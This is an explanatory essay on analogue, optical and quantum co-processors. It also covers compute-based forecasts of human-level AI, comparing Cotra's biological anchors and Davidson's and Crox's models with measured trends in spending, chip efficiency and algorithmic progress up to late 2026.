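HERMES, an IBM research chip from 2023 with 64 such grids, is less energy-efficient when it computes more precisely. According to figures collected by Katti and colleagues, it performs 9.76 trillion operations a second per watt in its less precise mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one. The second figure is lower than the H100's rating. The chip also has to convert digital inputs into voltages and then convert the output currents back into numbers.

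In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design that uses analogue memory for attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the ones before it. They calculated that this step could run up to 100 times faster and use up to 10,000 times less energy than on GPUs, with results similar to those of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The figures come from simulated circuits and cover only attention. If attention used a third of a model's energy, eliminating that use would reduce the total by only a third.

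### Multiplying with light

The basic part of an optical processor is an interferometer, which splits a beam of light between two paths, delays the light in one and brings the two beams together again. All the light leaves through one exit if the two waves arrive in step, half of it does if one wave is a quarter of a wavelength behind, and none does if it is half a wavelength behind. Setting the delay therefore multiplies the light's intensity by a chosen number between 0 and 1. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix in the time the light takes to cross the chip.

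Optical processors and quantum algorithms both rely on interference, but 64 beams of light carry only 64 amplitudes, whereas 64 qubits can carry 2⁶⁴. Analogue and optical processors change the model of computation because their elementary steps act on continuous quantities instead of bits, but under the extended Church-Turing thesis they can't turn an exponential task into a polynomial one. They can only do matrix multiplication faster or with less energy.

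*Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the largest photonic chips. One handles 64 inputs with more than 16,000 components and finishes each step in under 10 nanoseconds. The American company Lightmatter described another in 2025, with four 128-by-128 cores. It runs standard networks for recognising images (ResNet) and processing text (BERT) at 65.5 trillion operations a second, with nearly the precision of an electronic chip.

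Lightmatter's processor, including the electronics around its optical cores, used 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of laser light. It performed about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, while an H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion for numbers of the same length. The optical multiplication takes very little energy, but the processor has to turn numbers into light and back, and electronic circuits do everything that isn't a matrix multiplication. By contrast, Qin and colleagues cite 160 trillion operations a second per watt for Taichi, an optical design with less flexible parts. *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* criticises researchers in this field for usually reporting a few such measures and rarely testing a complete system.

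Optical parts can't shrink as far as transistors either. A channel that guides light has to be a few hundred nanometres wide to keep the light from escaping, and an interferometer is usually many micrometres long. The number of interferometers in a mesh also grows with the square of the number of inputs. Qin and colleagues hope to send several colours of light through each channel at once, so that the same parts can do more calculations.

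### What classical chips contribute

The chip industry helps all four families of machine, although adding transistors doesn't make qubits more stable, stop memory cells from drifting or shorten the wavelength of light. Intel makes Loihi 2 on a 7-nanometre process, and IBM put HERMES's memory cells on top of ordinary 14-nanometre circuits. TSMC, Intel, GlobalFoundries and other chipmakers already offer some of the memory types that analogue designs need, though their versions store only one bit per cell. Optical chips are made in factories with similar equipment, and Lightmatter's processor contains about 50 billion transistors as well as a million optical parts.

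Quantum computers depend on classical ones throughout. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) notes that Helios can do classical calculations mid-run and use the results to determine its next operations. Error correction needs this because the decoder has to keep up with the error checks. Lavasani and colleagues decoded their data after the experiment, but they also trained neural networks to decode using data from a Helios simulator. These networks took only a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time Helios takes to produce the data. A superconducting machine produces a round thousands of times faster, so its decoder needs much faster hardware.

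Classical simulation also helps designers find mistakes before they build anything. These benefits support part of the argument that better components lead to new kinds of machine, since cheap transistors supply the parts around each machine's unusual core. However, cheap transistors do not supply the core itself, and they also improve the GPUs it competes with.

### Why they are co-processors

Designers mostly attach these devices to ordinary computers. An optical mesh can multiply matrices but can't store a document, and a quantum computer would be extremely slow at running a payroll. Even Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer for only one step. *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* describes a European project that plans to put optical, neuromorphic and in-memory units on a shared network with conventional processors, which would load data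 into these units and start them. The project's compiler would translate a neural network into steps and send each to a suitable unit.

A co-processor also avoids some of the problems that defeated the rival machines of the 1980s. Customers can keep their existing software and move only the part that benefits, so the new device needs fewer buyers to justify its cost. By Amdahl's law, the part that isn't moved limits the overall speedup, and converting signals between the two devices reduces it further. A quantum computer is less affected when the classical alternative would take centuries, because a few hours of ordinary processing before and after the quantum computation would hardly matter.

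## 2020 to 2026: forecasts built on training compute, and how they have fared

Quantum computers and other unusual machines stayed mostly in laboratories while AI companies trained much larger models on classical chips. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must run to match a brain. From 2020, the most influential forecasts instead estimated training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model.

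The two quantities are very different. When a language model reads or writes a token, each of its weights takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust a weight takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as using it. So

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Running it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The graphics card that met Moravec's forecast in 2025 does about 10¹⁴ operations a second. With enough fast memory, the card could run GPT-3 at almost 300 tokens a second, but training the model on it would take about 100 years.

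### Cotra's biological anchors

According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated compute as a key bottleneck. She did not claim that compute alone was enough. Developers would also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find suitable training tasks, but her defenders argued that anyone who could spend billions of dollars on compute could probably afford these too.

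She started from estimates of the brain's computing speed, which Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had just reviewed. He compared several methods, such as counting the signals between neurons, scaling up from programs that do the same job as a known part of the brain, and working out how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. Most of his figures fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, a range of about thirteen doublings that includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

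Cotra estimated how much training an artificial brain would need by using several biological quantities as stand-ins. She called these anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
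| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems in the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | 10% |

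The lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain does in its first thirty years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is only three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Since GPT-3 was nowhere near transforming the economy, Cotra had reason to give this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor is more than 10⁴⁰ operations, most of them performed by tiny worms.

Task length matters for the neural network anchors because a system can't learn from an attempt until there is feedback on it. Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹⁵ attempts. Training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations if each attempt lasts one second, and 10³⁵ if each lasts 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours).

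Critics found some of the anchors bizarre, especially the worms. But Alexander (2026) points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so a forecaster who kept only the brain-sized network with medium tasks would get nearly the same date.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra next forecast how quickly developers would be able to afford more training. She used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress:

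effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic gain.

She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, slightly slower than a two-year doubling implies. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two and a half years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. After that, it would grow with that economy at 3 per cent a year.

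The spending figure looked high at the time. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares it with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Its superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, expected the most expensive run of 2024 to use about $35 million of computation.

Cotra had much less evidence about algorithms, and said she had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative system would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She assumed that efficiency would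 improve by roughly 30 per cent a year.

A simplified calculation shows how such rates produce a date. If a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, a $1 billion run performs 4 × 10²⁶. With algorithms that have improved by 30 per cent a year since 2020, this is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations using 2020 algorithms. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets then each multiply effective compute by 1.32 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 1.3, for a combined factor of about 2.3. If spending reaches its cap after twenty years, effective compute passes 10³⁵ in about 2048.

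Cotra's full model spread the requirement across all the anchors and gave a median of about 2050, or 2053 by Alexander's account. In 2022 she revised her own estimate to about 2040.

Her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023. His version, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, includes AI systems that do part of the work before any system can do all of it. In this version, investors spend more as these systems become useful, and the systems speed up research on chips and algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, measured by economic value.

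At 2.5-fold growth a year, covering that distance would take ten years. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected it to take about three because of the extra money and automated research. His revision moved the central date to the early 2040s. In his framework, as Open Philanthropy describes it, developers reach this level by improving and enlarging current kinds of systems, without discovering a fundamentally new kind.

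### Would a new method overturn the calculation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach of forecasting AI from the brain's computation in 2021. An engineered system might use far more or far less computation than the brain, and Yudkowsky saw no argument connecting the two amounts. The computation a task takes depends on the method, and nobody in 2020 knew which method would eventually work.

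Examples from ordinary computing support Yudkowsky. No forecaster could have predicted the gain from Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem by extending the trend in how fast computers checked tours. Deep learning had surprised people who were extrapolating from earlier kinds of AI. Yudkowsky also thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first.

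Cotra's report allowed for breakthroughs, and its argument did not require deep learning to be the technique that succeeds. But her model could represent better methods only as a multiplier on compute, which works if improvements arrive in many small steps but not if one discovery changes what compute can achieve.

A later essay, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, argues that combining rough guesses works only if each guess has some connection with the truth. If someone multiplies five such guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7, which is good for a rough estimate. Averaging several anchors likewise helps only if they are noisy measurements of the right quantity.

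### Is it Moore's law in disguise?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the forecast depends on Moore's law continuing. If the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, developers will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. The long discussion of brains and worms therefore affects only which date the forecast gives, since the assumption about chips already guarantees that it will give one.

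The simplified calculation supports this. If chips stop getting cheaper in 2025 and nothing else changes, effective compute passes 10³⁵ in 2070 instead of 2048. For most of that time, spending is at its cap and only algorithms improve much.

Alexander replies that Moore's law is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. This comparison makes the assumption look safer than it was. A meteor strike is very unlikely in any given decade, whereas chip designers were already reporting in 2020 that the old rate of improvement was ending. But he is right that a forecast that depends on an assumption can still show what follows from it. Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition, and this turned out to matter more than his main point.

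### How the inputs turned out

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox checked Davidson's version of the model against newer data from Epoch AI. The table uses the growth rates he reports. The spending figure in the first column is the product of three of the model's settings (1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03).

| Growth factor per year | Davidson's model | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9 | 2.5 |
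| Operations per dollar | Only slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Training compute | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic gain | About 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 12 |

These differences compound quickly. In five years, effective compute grows about 100-fold at the model's rate and about 250,000-fold at the measured one.

Alexander's own comparison a year later puts measured growth at 10.7 times a year, combining 3.6 for training compute and 3.0 for algorithms. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6 overall. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is his measured figure for training compute alone and Crox gives 2.5 for the model.

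Alexander concludes that both forecasters were nearly right about hardware prices and spending, and far too low on algorithms. This is fair for Cotra's spending forecast. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5, while the superforecasters' $35 million for the previous year was too low by a factor of about 11. Alexander's conclusion is less fair for Davidson's growth rates, because underestimated growth in training compute accounts for nearly half of the total error on a logarithmic scale, by Crox's figures.

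Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was low partly because her source had studied the task of matching AlexNet's performance. By 2019 this was easy, and researchers had little reason to keep reducing the compute it required. Alexander reports later findings that measured progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had then lowered her estimate further, for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

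The true rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on standard texts falls by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher figure when developers are matching what a leading model can already do. It also notes that this figure may be too high, for example because newer models may have seen the test questions during training.

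Replacing Cotra's 30 per cent with a threefold yearly gain changes the simplified calculation more than anything that happens to chips.

| Assumptions | Year effective compute passes 10³⁵ |
|---|---|
| Rates close to Cotra's | 2048 |
| The same, but chips stop getting cheaper in 2025 | 2070 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 | 2033 |
| Both changes | 2035 |

If chips stop getting cheaper, the forecast date moves back by 22 years when algorithmic progress is slow and by two years when it is fast. Nostalgebraist's objection was therefore strong against Cotra's original model but is much weaker against the corrected one.

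That result assumes that algorithms improve independently of hardware, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review by a University of Chicago group, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so a researcher with only a small computer could have tried it and reasonably given up.

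### What the corrected date depends on

Alexander says that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once Crox has put in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox raised the growth rates, but he also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, a factor of 5,000.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
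| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox considered slower and faster scenarios and put his overall estimate at about 2030. For the lower requirement, he started from a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that the best of them had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, and used Davidson's model to work out how much more it would take to get from 2.5 per cent to 100. Crox also tested starting values from 1 to 10 per cent, and admitted that the starting value is hard to ground in evidence.

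Half of the move from 2040 comes from measurement, and the rest comes from a new estimate of N, which has been a problem for these forecasts since Moravec's. Nobody can check that estimate yet, because no AI system has automated the economy.

The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a related weakness in Cotra's report. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, but the estimate should have depended on the state of AI in 2020.

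According to Alexander, the model also gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those now typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out that Cotra used fixed values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. Using a range for each would have made the early dates look less improbable.

Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to score. Alexander sees no new method that invalidated the calculation, and thinks progress has stayed smooth and measurable. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disagrees, citing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models do better with extra computation at the time of use, which Cotra's forecast did not count. One reader replied that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training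 runs for long.

Reasoning models weaken a forecast that tracks only training compute, but they are the same kind of neural network running on the same kind of chip, a much smaller change than the upheaval Yudkowsky described. He was right that 2050 was probably too late, but the evidence so far suggests that this was mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

### How much came from better chips

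Training compute has grown far faster than any version of Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years would have produced an eightfold increase in six years and would take about 27 years to produce a 10,000-fold one.

Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly rise in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured yearly growth in training compute. Taking logarithms converts the two factors into doublings per year, which can be added, so each factor's contribution can be expressed as a share of the total.

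| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.5 | 1.81 | 78% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Measured total | 5 | 2.32 | 100% |

Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending for the rest. These shares are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, partly because of rounding and partly because Epoch AI measures training compute from 2020 but chip performance per dollar only from 2023. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, better chips account for only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute.

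This is a smaller role than Moravec or Kurzweil gave hardware, since both assumed that a machine of roughly fixed price would keep getting faster. At Epoch AI's rate for chips, a developer with a constant budget would have had about 11 times as much compute after six years. But budgets grew because customers and investors thought the results were worth paying for, and at 2020 prices those results would have cost about 11 times as much. Chips therefore had a larger influence than their share of the growth suggests, though nobody can say exactly how much larger.

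Companies spent the money on more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, and expects this to stop. A company that wants the best model it can have by a certain date gains training time by starting early, but commits itself to older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years achieves a total proportional to

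L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With chips improving 1.49-fold and algorithms threefold a year, g is about 1.5, so a run longer than about eight months would be worse than a shorter one that started later. This assumes that the company can't change its chips or methods partway through.

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long either. Starting from $400 million in 2025, a single run would cost about $210 billion in 2030. Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI chips would double every year. Crox expected electricity to become a serious limit at about 10²⁹ operations, roughly 3,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take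 five years.

For now, spending on compute is still growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. These totals include running models for customers as well as training them.

If growth in training spending eventually slowed to that of the economy, at 3 per cent a year, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase, which now takes 17 months, would take more than five years. Almost all of that growth would come from chips, so forecasts would depend much more on hardware progress than they do today.

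### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Both kinds run on classical stored-program machines with specialised processors. AI progress sped up while the computing paradigm stayed the same, so an unchanged paradigm is not evidence that progress will stop.

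Most forecasters now give earlier dates than Cotra did in 2020. In February 2026 Alexander described the usual range as the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. Crox's scenarios show how far such dates depend on hardware, though the scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how much more effective compute full automation requires.

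| Scenario | Full automation | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2026 | Continues at about four times a year |
| Central | 2027 or 2028 | Slows to 2.5 times by about 2029 |
| Conservative | 2035 or 2036 | Slows to 1.5 times by the early 2030s |

The aggressive scenario has failed, since no AI system can do every job at the end of 2026. The conservative scenario has problems too. It assumed that investors would lose interest, which has not happened, and that each leading company would spend at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware until 2035. Anthropic is already spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, though only part of that is for training.

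Other forecasters have stopped deriving the compute requirement from biology. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes its predecessors, from Moravec to Davidson, as estimating how much compute human-level AI needs and then predicting when developers will have it. A common alternative is to extend a trend in what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster from 2024. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest when the horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months.

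A horizon that starts at 16 hours needs 3.4 doublings to reach a month of work (about 170 hours), which takes two years at seven months per doubling. Chips don't appear in the forecast, but it still depends on them if growing compute drives the trend. If algorithms improve only as fast as researchers get more compute for experiments, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year would slow the whole trend by a factor of four. Reaching the month-long horizon would then take eight years.

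Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research reject that link. They think AI systems could find better algorithms quickly enough to sustain progress on existing chips. The University of Chicago group's findings count against this, because they suggest that human and AI researchers alike would still need large computers to discover which ideas work. But the group studied past advances made by people, and AI systems might learn more from each experiment.

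Some of the slower forecasts are for a different event, the automation of the whole economy, including physical work. Researchers at Epoch AI have given dates in the 2040s for this. They expect the last stages to be difficult, partly because people will be reluctant to hand over some tasks. Such a forecast can be right even if AI systems match people at office work many years earlier, and faster chips would do little to bring full automation forward.
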